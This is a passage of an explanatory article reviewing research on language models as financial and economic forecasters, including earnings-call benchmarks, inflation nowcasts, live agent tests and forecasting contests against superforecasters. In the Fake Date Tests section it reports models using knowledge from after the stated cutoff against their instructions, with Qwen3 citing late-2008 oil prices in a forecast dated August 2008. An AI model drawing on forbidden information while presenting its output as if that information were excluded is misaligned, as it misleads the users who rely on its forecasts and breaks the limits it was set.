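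On overnight news, the better embedding method had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 against GPT-4's 2.97, a difference that luck could explain given less than three years of data. The gap was wider on news from trading hours, at 1.71 against 2.63. Each regression was trained on six months of headlines, or roughly 20,000 overnight examples but only 5,000 from trading hours at the sample's average rate. That isn't much data for a method that uses 1,536 numbers per headline. Lopez-Lira and Tang didn't tune either approach carefully, so both could probably do better.

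The Sharpe ratio from trading on GPT-4's reading of overnight news fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this as suggestive evidence that investors were adopting language models and that their trading was removing the price drift after news. The fall is probably real, since it is about twice what luck would typically produce between two periods this short. But the timing only partly fits their explanation, because much of the fall came between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT didn't launch until the end of November 2022.

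OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this strategy was unavailable for more than half of the sample period. Koijen and Levy call this problem technological look-ahead bias. Testing after the training cutoff keeps future news out of the model, but the simulated investor still has a tool that real competitors lacked. The later, lower ratios are therefore a better guide to what an investor could have earned.

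### Adding news to a momentum strategy

Shares in large companies are cheaper to trade, and a fund that already buys them could use news to choose among them. Anic, Barbon and colleagues (2025) tried this with a momentum strategy in *ChatGPT in Systematic Investing*. At the end of each month, they took the 20% of S&P 500 companies whose shares had risen most over the past year, excluding the latest month. They gave a small OpenAI model the previous day's news about each company and asked for the probability that the rise would continue.

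They rescaled the answers to run from −1 to +1, kept the 50 companies with the highest scores and set the weights with this formula:

weight = weight by company size × 5^score

A company with a score of +1 got five times its normal weight, and one with a score of 0 kept its normal weight. Anic and colleagues then scaled the weights to add up to 100% and capped each holding at 15%.

They chose the number of companies, the multiplier of 5 and the other settings by trying 512 combinations on data from October 2019 to December 2023. They then tested the best combination on data from January 2024 to March 2025, all from after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The results below are after trading costs of 2 basis points.

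| January 2024 to March 2025 | Ordinary momentum | With news scores |
|---|---|---|
| Return per year | 24% | 30% |
| Volatility | 24% | 22% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Largest fall | 19% | 17% |

After adjustment for ordinary momentum, the news version had an alpha of 3.26% a year, significant only at the 10% level. Anic and colleagues urge caution because the period is so short. The adjustment also leaves out other factors, such as company size. The largest companies get the most press coverage and did very well in 2024, so the scores could have helped partly by shifting the portfolio towards them.

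It is also unclear why one day's news should help for a whole month. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample, the drift lasted about two days. If that holds for the S&P 500, most of a month's extra return must come from something else, perhaps lasting differences between companies that tend to get good press and those that don't. Detailed instructions explaining the strategy gave a slightly lower Sharpe ratio than a brief version, and five days of news did only marginally better than one.

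Longer documents may contain more information than headlines. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) uses several language models to turn brokers' reports into return forecasts, and reports that the resulting portfolios did even better after the models' training cutoffs than in the full sample. But the period after the cutoffs is short, starting in spring 2024 at the earliest. When the models were given only the sections on company strategy, the best model's portfolio earned nearly three times as much as the worst model's, which suggests the estimates are still imprecise.

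### Explaining price moves instead of predicting them

Koijen and Levy measure how well AI explains a share's return around an earnings announcement, using only what was available at the time. They don't test forecasts of later returns because backtests on historical data suffer from look-ahead bias, and because investors who adopt AI change prices, which may remove the patterns that the AI learned to exploit. Competition can eliminate a drift in later returns, but shares will still move when a company reports surprising results, so researchers can repeat the measurement every quarter. With about 2,000 announcements a quarter, they also don't have to wait years for a useful sample.

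The test in late 2025 covered 1,849 announcements, according to CXO Advisory, a digest of investment research. Three leading models read the transcript of each company's earnings call and predicted the market's reaction. Koijen and Levy then estimated how much of the variation in returns this kind of regression could explain:

return beyond the market's = a + b × earnings surprise + c × AI prediction + unexplained part

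The earnings surprise, the gap between reported earnings per share and analysts' consensus forecast, has been the standard explanation for same-day returns for decades. On its own, it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those returns, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, or 8% according to the paper's abstract. Adding the models' readings of the transcripts raised the figure to between 11% and 16%. Summaries about one twenty-eighth as long worked almost as well as the transcripts.

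Koijen and Levy then tried to improve the models' instructions. One procedure taught the models to treat good news as already priced in, which mostly corrected their excessive optimism. Another, agentic context engineering, helped more. It compares each prediction with what happened, then adds or revises rules in a rulebook without rewriting the whole text. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it raised the explained share to between 17% and 19%.

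An advantage of the rules is that people can read them, unlike the millions of numbers in a neural network. One rule is to expect a fall when an unprofitable company's revenue is growing by more than 30% but its losses aren't shrinking. Some rules are suspiciously specific. One applies when near-record profit margins include a one-off gain (from precious metals, for example), equipment or supplies have failed in the same quarter, and sales in a major region have dropped by more than 15%. This rule seems to describe one company's bad quarter and may never apply again.

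More than 80% of the variation remains unexplained. If shares typically move 8% on the day of an announcement, a system that explains 19% of the variation reduces the typical error from 8% to 7.2% (8% × √(1 − 0.19)). Some of the unexplained variation must depend on things a transcript doesn't contain, such as what investors privately expected and what competitors reported that day. Koijen and Levy plan to add other companies' calls and each company's history.

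A high score on this benchmark wouldn't necessarily produce a profit, for the same reason that the 90% hit rate wouldn't. Companies usually publish their results before the call, so part of the market's reaction is over by the time a transcript exists. The benchmark is better evidence of how well AI understands that reaction than of whether it could trade profitably, and it should get more reliable as it covers more quarters. In July 2026, Koijen and Levy opened it to outside entrants in partnership with the trading firm Optiver.

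### GPT-4 as a financial analyst

In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 company accounts without names and asked whether the next year's earnings would rise or fall. GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, compared with 53% for human analysts, according to CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?* The accounts ran from 1968 to 2023, while the analysts' forecasts covered fewer companies and ran from 1983 to 2021.

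Without special training, GPT-4 matched a neural network built for the task, which scored 60.4%. The network reached 63.2% when it also received GPT-4's written analysis, according to *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*, a policy brief by the same researchers. They also reported that trading on GPT-4's predictions earned a higher Sharpe ratio than trading on other models', and that GPT-4's accuracy didn't come from memory.

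The study is now best read as part of the history of this research. Nikolaev withdrew the preprint in February 2025, and the publisher of the policy brief has temporarily withdrawn it for revision at the author's request. Neither notice explains what needed revising, so the withdrawals don't show that the result was wrong. But most of the test years fell before GPT-4's training cutoff, and the model may have recognised companies from their figures even with the names removed.

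Levy's *Caution Ahead* has since challenged this kind of finding more broadly. It examines how AI models handle numbers and how much they benefit from look-ahead bias, and attributes much of their apparent superiority in accounting and finance to modelling artefacts. Removing names may also make a model look worse than it is. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), scores from original earnings-call transcripts predicted credit downgrades better than scores from anonymised ones, even after the training cutoff, when the model couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

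Later work has found that performance depends heavily on the set-up. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, had GPT forecast earnings from companies' results announcements. GPT focused on much the same passages as human readers, but this didn't always make its forecasts more accurate, and its reasoning about numbers varied greatly across contexts. Its errors were smaller when it relied on the same measures as analysts. Mirova, an asset manager, puts the difference at 16.8% for a one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap. However, the overlap was also greater for companies with detailed disclosures and many analysts, whose earnings may simply be easier to forecast.

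Shaffer and Wang asked a model to estimate a company's core earnings, the profit left after removing one-off items, from its annual report. When the instructions led the model through the task in steps, its estimates predicted later earnings better than reported profit or the estimates it made from a single simple request. An investor can check such an estimate line by line against the annual report, unlike a bare prediction that earnings will rise.

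## Estimating inflation, growth and employment

Share prices react to news about the economy as well as about single companies, but official economic figures come out late. The US government publishes consumer price figures about two weeks after the month ends, and economic growth figures about a month after the quarter ends. A nowcast estimates an indicator for the current or just-finished period before the official release. By late April, for example, an economist nowcasting first-quarter growth has three months of data on retail sales, factory output and jobs. Forecasting inflation a year ahead is much harder, because most of what will determine it hasn't happened yet.

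### What an estimate has to beat

The simplest baseline is a time-series model, which predicts an indicator from its own past. A basic version is

next value = constant + b × latest value

If a model forecasts next month's inflation as 0.4 percentage points plus 0.8 times this month's rate, inflation of 4% this month leads to forecasts of 3.6% for next month and 3.3% for the month after. Later forecasts approach a long-run average of 2%. Such models are hard to beat over short periods because inflation and unemployment usually change slowly.

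A tougher baseline is a nowcast from a regional bank of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Cleveland Fed estimates inflation from recent inflation figures, daily oil prices and weekly gasoline prices. The Atlanta Fed estimates the components of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, from the same public data that government statisticians use.

The toughest benchmark for AI forecasts is usually the consensus forecast. Bloomberg surveys professional economists, as many as 80 for the most popular indicators, and lets them revise their estimates until the official release. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the consensus with five months of US inflation figures and found that it was within 0.1 percentage points in four of them.

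Tests on past data can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is, because governments revise their figures. Suppose officials first report that the economy grew by 1% in a quarter, and two years later change this to a fall of 1%. A model given the revised figure can easily "predict" the recession that followed, while economists at the time had only the 1% growth figure. A fair test uses only the numbers that were public on the day of the forecast. Researchers can do this with an ordinary statistical model by giving it old editions of the data, but a language model may have been trained on every edition.

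### Impressive forecasts of the past

Early studies suggested that language models could forecast as accurately as professionals. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) had Google's PaLM forecast US inflation for past dates, and Zhao and colleagues describe its forecasts as comparable in accuracy to those from a survey of professional forecasters and from the Federal Reserve's staff.

Other researchers built synthetic panels by asking a model to forecast as a series of different economists, then compared the results with a real survey. Hansen and colleagues simulated the US Survey of Professional Forecasters this way, and Iadisernia and Camassa used GPT-4o to simulate the European Central Bank's panel. The forecasts in a synthetic panel are not separate opinions, because they all come from one model with the same training data. Zhao and colleagues object that these studies tested the models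 on dates their training data may have covered.

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how accurately Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web access, could recall quarterly economic figures going back to the 1940s. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.6 for growth in industrial production. Its answers followed the broad pattern of booms and recessions but missed many of the swings between quarters.

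The model also mixed up first-release and revised GDP figures. When Crane and colleagues asked for the final, revised growth figure, the answers best matched a blend of 59% revised figure and 41% first release. When they asked for the first release, the best match was 66% first release and 34% revised figure. A model asked to forecast as if it were 2008 may therefore be using corrections that the government made years later.

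Claude's memory of when figures came out was also imperfect. For each of 13 indicators, Crane and colleagues asked it which month's data were the latest available on each day over about 60 weeks from January 2014. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose data hadn't been published yet. For example, the December 2014 jobs report came out unusually late, on January 9, but Claude's answers treated it as public about a week earlier. The opposite mistake, overlooking data that were already out, was even more common.

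When Crane and colleagues told the same model to forecast one quarter ahead for dates between 1995 and 2019, it was about as accurate as the professional survey and often slightly better. They warn that this may overstate its forecasting ability. Telling the model to ignore information from after the forecast date made it only modestly less accurate than letting it use all its information, which would be odd if it had really ignored the outcomes. They suggest that its recall of the outcomes was good enough to contaminate the forecasts but too imprecise to make them perfect.

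### The same economy in 2005 and 2030

*Fake Date Tests*, by two economists at the Bank of Russia, offers a way to check whether a model is forecasting from the data it receives. One prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, along with the latest interest rate, inflation and growth figures. Another gives the same figures but changes the date to February 15, 2030. Both tell the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and ask for a forecast one year ahead. If the model follows these instructions, its forecast should not depend on which date it was given.

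The economists ran 100 forecasts per prompt for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed the test on interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps between forecasts made with the real date and with the 2030 date were widest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. Given the real date, the models treated these figures as the start of a recession. Given the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation and forecast higher values for all three indicators.

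This doesn't prove that the models used hindsight. A real forecaster in November 2008 also knew that banks were failing, so a model could use that knowledge, against its instructions, without knowing how the crisis ended. Models can also be sensitive to the date for no good reason, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the month. But there was a clear case of hindsight in a second version of the test, which let the models use knowledge up to the forecast date. Forecasting from August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009" to justify its answer.

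A model's training data includes thousands of articles about a past year such as 2008. If the model has no access to current information, its only information about next year is what the user types in. Because of this difference in background information, its accuracy on past dates would overstate its accuracy on future ones, even if it had not memorized any outcomes.

### Asking GPT-4 Turbo about the real future

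Four economists, two of them at the San Francisco Fed, avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes were known. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation in the current month and each of the next 12. They repeated the question every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025. They later asked the same question for each day from January 2019 to April 2024, telling the model not to use information from after that day.

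The table compares its nowcasts with the Cleveland Fed's, using the average of each forecaster's estimates within the month. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points of annual inflation.

| | January 2019 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the training data include the outcome? | Yes | Perhaps for some months | No |
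| GPT-4 Turbo, typical error | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Cleveland Fed, typical error | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, wrong about direction | 24% of months | 67% | 54% |
| Cleveland Fed, wrong about direction | 18% of months | 8% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the last period, but only because inflation had become steadier and easier to predict, so a comparison with the Cleveland Fed is more informative. The Cleveland Fed's typical error was about two thirds the size of GPT-4 Turbo's on the early dates, but only a little over one third in the last period, when GPT-4 Turbo was forecasting the real future. GPT-4 Turbo also did no better than chance at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

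The longer forecasts were worse. For more than a year, whenever Alam and colleagues asked the model to forecast the next 12 months, it gave nearly the same forecast, which started at about the same level and followed much the same shape.

Alam and colleagues also found signs that hindsight had helped on the early dates. When they set the date to May 2021 and asked about inflation a year later, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the actual figure of 8.5%. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous decade, so hardly anyone would have predicted 8.6% at the time.

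GPT-4 Turbo's poor forecasts of the real future are unsurprising, because it had no web access and its information about the economy ended in 2023, a year or two earlier. The study's more useful finding is that the same model's answers to the same question looked respectable for past dates, so anyone relying on that test would have badly misjudged how well it could forecast.

### Agents that can look things up

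Zhao and colleagues ran a live test of newer models. From December 2025 to May 2026, four agents with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour until each official release. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

An error of 0.1 percentage points matters a lot for inflation and very little for retail sales, so Zhao and colleagues needed a way to combine the indicators. They weighted each one by how much it moves share prices. First they measured how far an agent's estimate was from the Bloomberg consensus:

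implied surprise = (agent's estimate − consensus forecast) ÷ usual size of surprises in that indicator

Then they converted this into a prediction for S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the main US share index, from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it:

predicted return = sensitivity × implied surprise

They estimated the sensitivities from releases between 2010 and October 2025. A typical upward surprise in consumer price inflation lowered share prices by 11.2 basis points, while one in a leading survey of manufacturers raised them by 10.4. For sales of existing homes, the effect was only 0.5. The final score compares the agent's squared errors in predicting returns with those of the consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and so a return of zero:

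score = (consensus errors − agent's errors) ÷ (consensus errors + agent's errors)

An agent scores 0 if it does as well as the consensus, and above 0 if it does better. Suppose the consensus for inflation is 3.2%, surprises are usually about 0.1 points, and an agent estimates 3.3%. The return predicted from the agent's estimate is −11.2 basis points. If shares then fall by 15 basis points, the consensus has a squared error of 15², or 225, and the agent has one of 3.8², or about 14. The agent scores (225 − 14) ÷ (225 + 14), or 0.88, for this release. If it had estimated 3.1%, it would have scored −0.51.

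The score doesn't use the official figure itself. If the agent correctly estimated inflation at 3.3% but shares rose by 5 basis points for some other reason, it would score −0.83. This noise should average out over many releases, but the test included at most about 77.

| | Score, last estimate before release | Score, estimates from the day before | Share of market moves called correctly, weighted by size |
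|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.017 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.007 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.132 | 43% |
| Time-series model | −0.118 | −0.118 | 50–57% |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.168 | 57% |

GPT-5 tied with the consensus. Its score of 0.004 means its squared error was about 0.8% lower, far too little to distinguish from luck. Still, a tie is impressive for software that anyone could rent, because the consensus combines the work of dozens of professionals, some with expensive private data. The agents don't seem to have tied by copying the consensus, since their last estimates typically differed from it by about 0.4 times the usual surprise and didn't move closer to it as the release approached.

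The agents did best on output and housing. GPT-5 scored +0.057 on output and related indicators, and Qwen3-235B scored +0.060 on housing. Zhao and colleagues think this is because fresh data, such as figures on mortgage applications, keep arriving in the weeks before these releases. The average agent beat the consensus on only four of the 16 indicators. Retail sales and two measures of consumer prices accounted for 87% of its overall shortfall. The consensus for inflation is so accurate that departing from it usually makes an agent's forecast worse.

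Every agent scored close to zero on employment and unemployment. Each category includes only a few indicators over five months, so differences between models within a category could easily be luck.

### Smaller departures from the consensus

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on releases from July 9 to August 7, 2026, and GPT-5's score fell to −0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 on its own and +0.020 as part of a team in which one agent researched each figure, another checked it independently and a third combined their answers.

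The team did better partly because it stayed closer to the consensus. Its implied surprises averaged 0.26 of the usual size, compared with 0.97 for Claude alone and 0.62 for the surprises that actually happened. Zhao and colleagues show that an agent beats the consensus only if

size of its predictions < 2 × correlation between its predictions and the outcomes

where size is measured relative to the outcomes. The team's correlation with market moves was 0.25, so its predictions could be up to half as large as the actual moves before they did more harm than good. They were a tenth as large. Claude alone had a slightly negative correlation, and no amount of caution would have lifted it above zero.

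If an AI agent's disagreements with the consensus have only weakly predicted what happens, anyone using its estimate should move only a small part of the way from the consensus towards the agent's number. But the team's result comes from a single month, and its lead over Claude alone on this score was not statistically significant.

### Why the two live studies disagree

*ChatMacro* suggests that language models are very poor at economic forecasting, while Zhao and colleagues find one that does as well as professional forecasters. The results differ partly because the models Zhao and colleagues tested were about two years newer and, unlike those in *ChatMacro*, could search the web.

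Web access alone doesn't seem to be enough for accurate forecasts. When Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the top ten Bing results, its forecasts varied more but didn't reliably improve. Qwen3-80B could search the web, but it kept its estimate of March 2026 inflation between 2.6% and 2.7% while energy prices were soaring. The official figure was 3.3%. GPT-5's estimates were mostly around 2.5% in the week before the release, but it raised them in the last two days and finished at 3.3%.

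Zhao and colleagues link GPT-5's revised estimate to a report on gasoline stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting, both published on April 8. The timing fits, but they didn't record what the agent read. Weekly gasoline prices for March were also public by then, so a good forecaster could have raised the estimate sooner. The Cleveland Fed's model, which uses those prices, had already raised its estimate.

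The studies also tested different forecast horizons. Alam and colleagues averaged nowcasts made during the month itself and also asked about the year ahead. Zhao and colleagues scored the last estimate before the release, when the month was over and much of the related data had been published. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from −0.029 to −0.132 when they used its estimates from one day earlier.

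Finally, *ChatMacro* covers only inflation, and there the two studies mostly agree. Zhao and colleagues' agents also struggled with inflation. In simulated bets on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on outcomes such as the inflation rate, the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast beat all four agents.

Both tested models that developers have since replaced, so neither gives a good estimate of what the best systems can do now. They are better evidence that models forecast more accurately with current data, over a short horizon and for an indicator on which the consensus forecast is weak.

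### When the economy changes direction

Most months resemble the month before, so a forecaster can build a good record by assuming recent trends will continue. But forecasts matter most just before a trend breaks. Zhao and colleagues describe three sharp reversals during their live test in which all four agents erred in the same direction.

| Monthly change | Official figure | Consensus | Range of the four agents |
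|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for durable goods, February 2026 | −1.4% | −1.2% | −0.5% to +0.9% |
| Industrial production, March 2026 | −0.5% | +0.1% | +0.15% to +0.3% |
| Retail sales, March 2026 | +1.7% | +1.4% | +0.4% to +0.6% |

The professionals were close on two of the three, so the information needed for a better estimate probably existed. The agents seem to have given too much weight to the recent trend.

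A related weakness of machine-learning models trained on economic data is that decision trees need a lot of data to approximate a straight-line relationship, because they have to build it out of steps. A researcher forecasting quarterly growth has only about 240 observations from the past 60 years. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) therefore combines trees with straight lines. The method builds a forecast in small stages. At each stage it fits both a small tree and a straight line based on one predictor, then keeps whichever works better on data left out of the fitting.

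From 2007 to 2019, this method's forecasts one quarter ahead had a typical error 33% lower than a simple time-series model's for unemployment and 12% lower for industrial production. Most of the gain came from fitting straight lines, which captured obvious relationships. For example, people who lose their jobs file for unemployment benefits, so new claims predict the unemployment rate almost mechanically.

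When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022, indicators such as the production of raw materials pointed to a recession, as they often had before. No recession came, and the linear part of the model made post-pandemic forecasts of several indicators worse. Housing was an exception, because higher rates slowed construction as the model predicted.

### Why almost everyone missed the 2021 inflation

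The rise in US inflation in 2021 is an even clearer case of forecasters going wrong by relying on past data. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) finds that monthly inflation, expressed as an annual rate, averaged 6.9% that year. The median professional forecast for the year was 2.5% in February and still 4.6% in November, when most of the year's figures had already been published. Machine-learning models and central banks missed the surge too.

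Stevanović blames the models less than the data they learned from. Inflation was low and stable for nearly four decades before 2021, so any method that treats all past years equally will mostly learn how prices behave in calm times. A simple time-series model fitted to the full history predicted about 3.5% for 2021. The same model fitted only to 1973–1980, a period of oil shocks and high inflation, came much closer. Another version kept the full history but added the model's errors from 1978 and 1979, and it predicted 6.8%.

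Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have chosen the 1970s as a guide in December 2020, when supply chains were under record strain, commodity prices were rising and interest rates were low. That is plausible, but picking the right decade is much easier afterwards. July 2008 also looked a bit like the 1970s, with oil prices near a record and inflation at 5.5%, but consumer prices were lower a year later.

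Language models are trained on many accounts of the 1970s, so they could in principle recognize a similar situation that a statistical model would miss. Stevanović asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast 2021 inflation while playing either an experienced economist or a young one. The models gave higher forecasts early on when playing the experienced economist, and the gap narrowed as more data came in. Similarly, in February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4% over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3%.

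Both models' training data probably included articles about the 2021 surge. Stevanović reasons that any hindsight would raise both personas' forecasts equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged, but the effect might not be equal. Many articles written after the surge said that people who remembered the 1970s had been quicker to worry, and a model told to play an older economist could reproduce that story.

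Neither live study included a recession or an inflation surge as large as the one in 2021. The closest event was the jump in energy prices in March 2026, when one agent's last estimate was exactly right, two were within about 0.1 points and one missed by 0.6. These estimates were all for a month that had already ended. Nobody has yet shown in a live test that a language model can predict a turning point a year ahead.

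### Why a good estimate may not make money

An estimate equal to the consensus gives an investor no reason to trade, because prices already roughly reflect it. An agent can also be as accurate as the consensus overall by being more accurate on some releases and less accurate on others. An investor who traded on every disagreement would then make money on some trades and lose it on the rest.

To profit, the agent has to be right when it disagrees with the consensus and the market has to react in the usual way, but neither is dependable. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a typical surprise in the unemployment rate moves share prices by 1.5 basis points, with a standard error of 1.8, so even a trader who knew the figure in advance couldn't be confident whether they would rise or fall.

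GPT-5 correctly predicted the direction of 57% of market moves, weighted by size. A trader who followed it would have gained 57% of the total movement and lost 43%, a net gain per trade of 14% of the average move. If shares typically move 15 basis points around a release, that is about 2 basis points per trade before costs. This edge may be luck, because chance alone would typically shift the percentage by about six points over 77 releases.

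## Forecasting events as probabilities

Official figures soon show how far off an estimate of next month's inflation was. A forecast that the central bank has a 30% chance of cutting interest rates by March is harder to judge. If the bank cuts rates, the forecaster may still have been right, because events with a 30% chance sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster's skill requires a record of many forecasts.

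### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a central bank holds ten meetings and cuts rates at three of them. Anna gives a 30% chance of a cut before every meeting, so she scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10, or 0.21. David gives 60% before four of the meetings, three of which end in a cut, and 10% before the other six, which all end without one. He scores (3 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.1²) ÷ 10, or 0.09.

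Anna is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. David is not, because his 60% events happened 75% of the time and his 10% events never happened. He still has much the better score, since his forecasts help someone tell the meetings apart and hers don't. A standard formula separates the two qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

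Uncertainty, 0.21 here, is the score a forecaster would get by quoting the overall frequency every time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Anna has no calibration error and no resolution, so she gets 0.21. David has a calibration error of 0.015 and a resolution of 0.135, so he gets 0.015 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.09.

A Brier score (lower is better) is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search or any other information. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while forecasting the overall frequency for every question would have scored 0.216. Newer and more expensive Claude models did no better than the others. Even this small lead may partly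 reflect memory, because some of the later questions resolved before the stated training cutoffs of three of the four models.

### How a forecasting system works

Systems that can look things up do much better. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. To forecast whether the central bank will cut rates by March, a system like this would run ten copies of an agent. Each one searches the news, reads the results and decides what to search for next. A good agent also looks for a base rate, such as how often the central bank has cut rates when inflation and unemployment were at similar levels. Each agent then estimates the probability of a cut.

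The ten answers can differ a lot, because one agent may miss a key article and another may pick the wrong base rate. Averaging the answers reduces the effect of these errors. If two agents answer 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09.

Next, a supervisor agent reads the ten explanations, looks for disagreements and runs its own searches to settle them. It replaces the average only when it is highly confident. When Alur and colleagues had a model read the ten forecasts and choose a number without further searching, it did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

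The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models are too cautious and drift towards 50%, so they stretch the odds:

corrected odds = original odds^1.73

This raises a 70% forecast to 81% and lowers a 30% forecast to 19%. The table shows scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
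| No search | 0.123 |
| Search, one agent | 0.118 |
| Search, average of ten agents | 0.114 |
| Average plus supervisor | 0.113 |
| Full system, with correction | 0.108 |

The correction helped more than the supervisor, but it can also make forecasts worse. If an event happens after a forecast of 30%, stretching the forecast to 19% worsens the score from 0.49 to 0.66. The correction also makes an overconfident model's forecasts worse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi and found them overconfident. They were also much less well calibrated than superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), whose typical calibration gap the paper puts at 3 to 5 percentage points. Anyone using such a correction should therefore fit it to their own system's record.

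### AI against the best human forecasters

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won it before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, a bot called Laertes was already leading and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

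Luck plays a part in who wins a contest with many entrants, and bots can update their forecasts day and night. Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters with strong records and the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, 56% of all questions were yes-or-no, 31% were numeric and 13% were multiple choice. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

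On a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

| Round | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

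A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 49% to the eventual outcome where the professionals gave 60%. At −0.26, the bots would have given 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six score points either way, so one team could still be noticeably better than the other.

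People did a little better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Results on ForecastBench are similar. The benchmark converts difficulty-adjusted Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Superforecasters typically score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

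But the human forecasts date from July 2024, so people and recent AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round of human forecasts.

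There is little evidence on economic and financial questions alone. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse on economics and finance than on politics, with more than 80 questions in each category. It suggests that models handle numbers badly, for example when separate questions ask whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. Newer systems may have overcome this. In the spring FutureEval round, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numeric questions and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, though only 27 questions were numeric. Li and colleagues had only 14 finance questions, and the Claude models' scores on them ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, so their results can't show whether newer models are still weaker on finance.

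### AI against the market's own probability

An investor has to forecast better than the market price, regardless of what experts think. On a prediction market, a $1 contract trading at 45 cents implies a probability of about 45%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls such markets the most accurate source of calibrated probabilities now available. They are especially hard to beat on central bank decisions. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, describes a study where Kalshi's prices did better than professional forecasters.

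Alur and colleagues compared their system with market prices in three tests, and kept those prices hidden from it in the live one.

| Test | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
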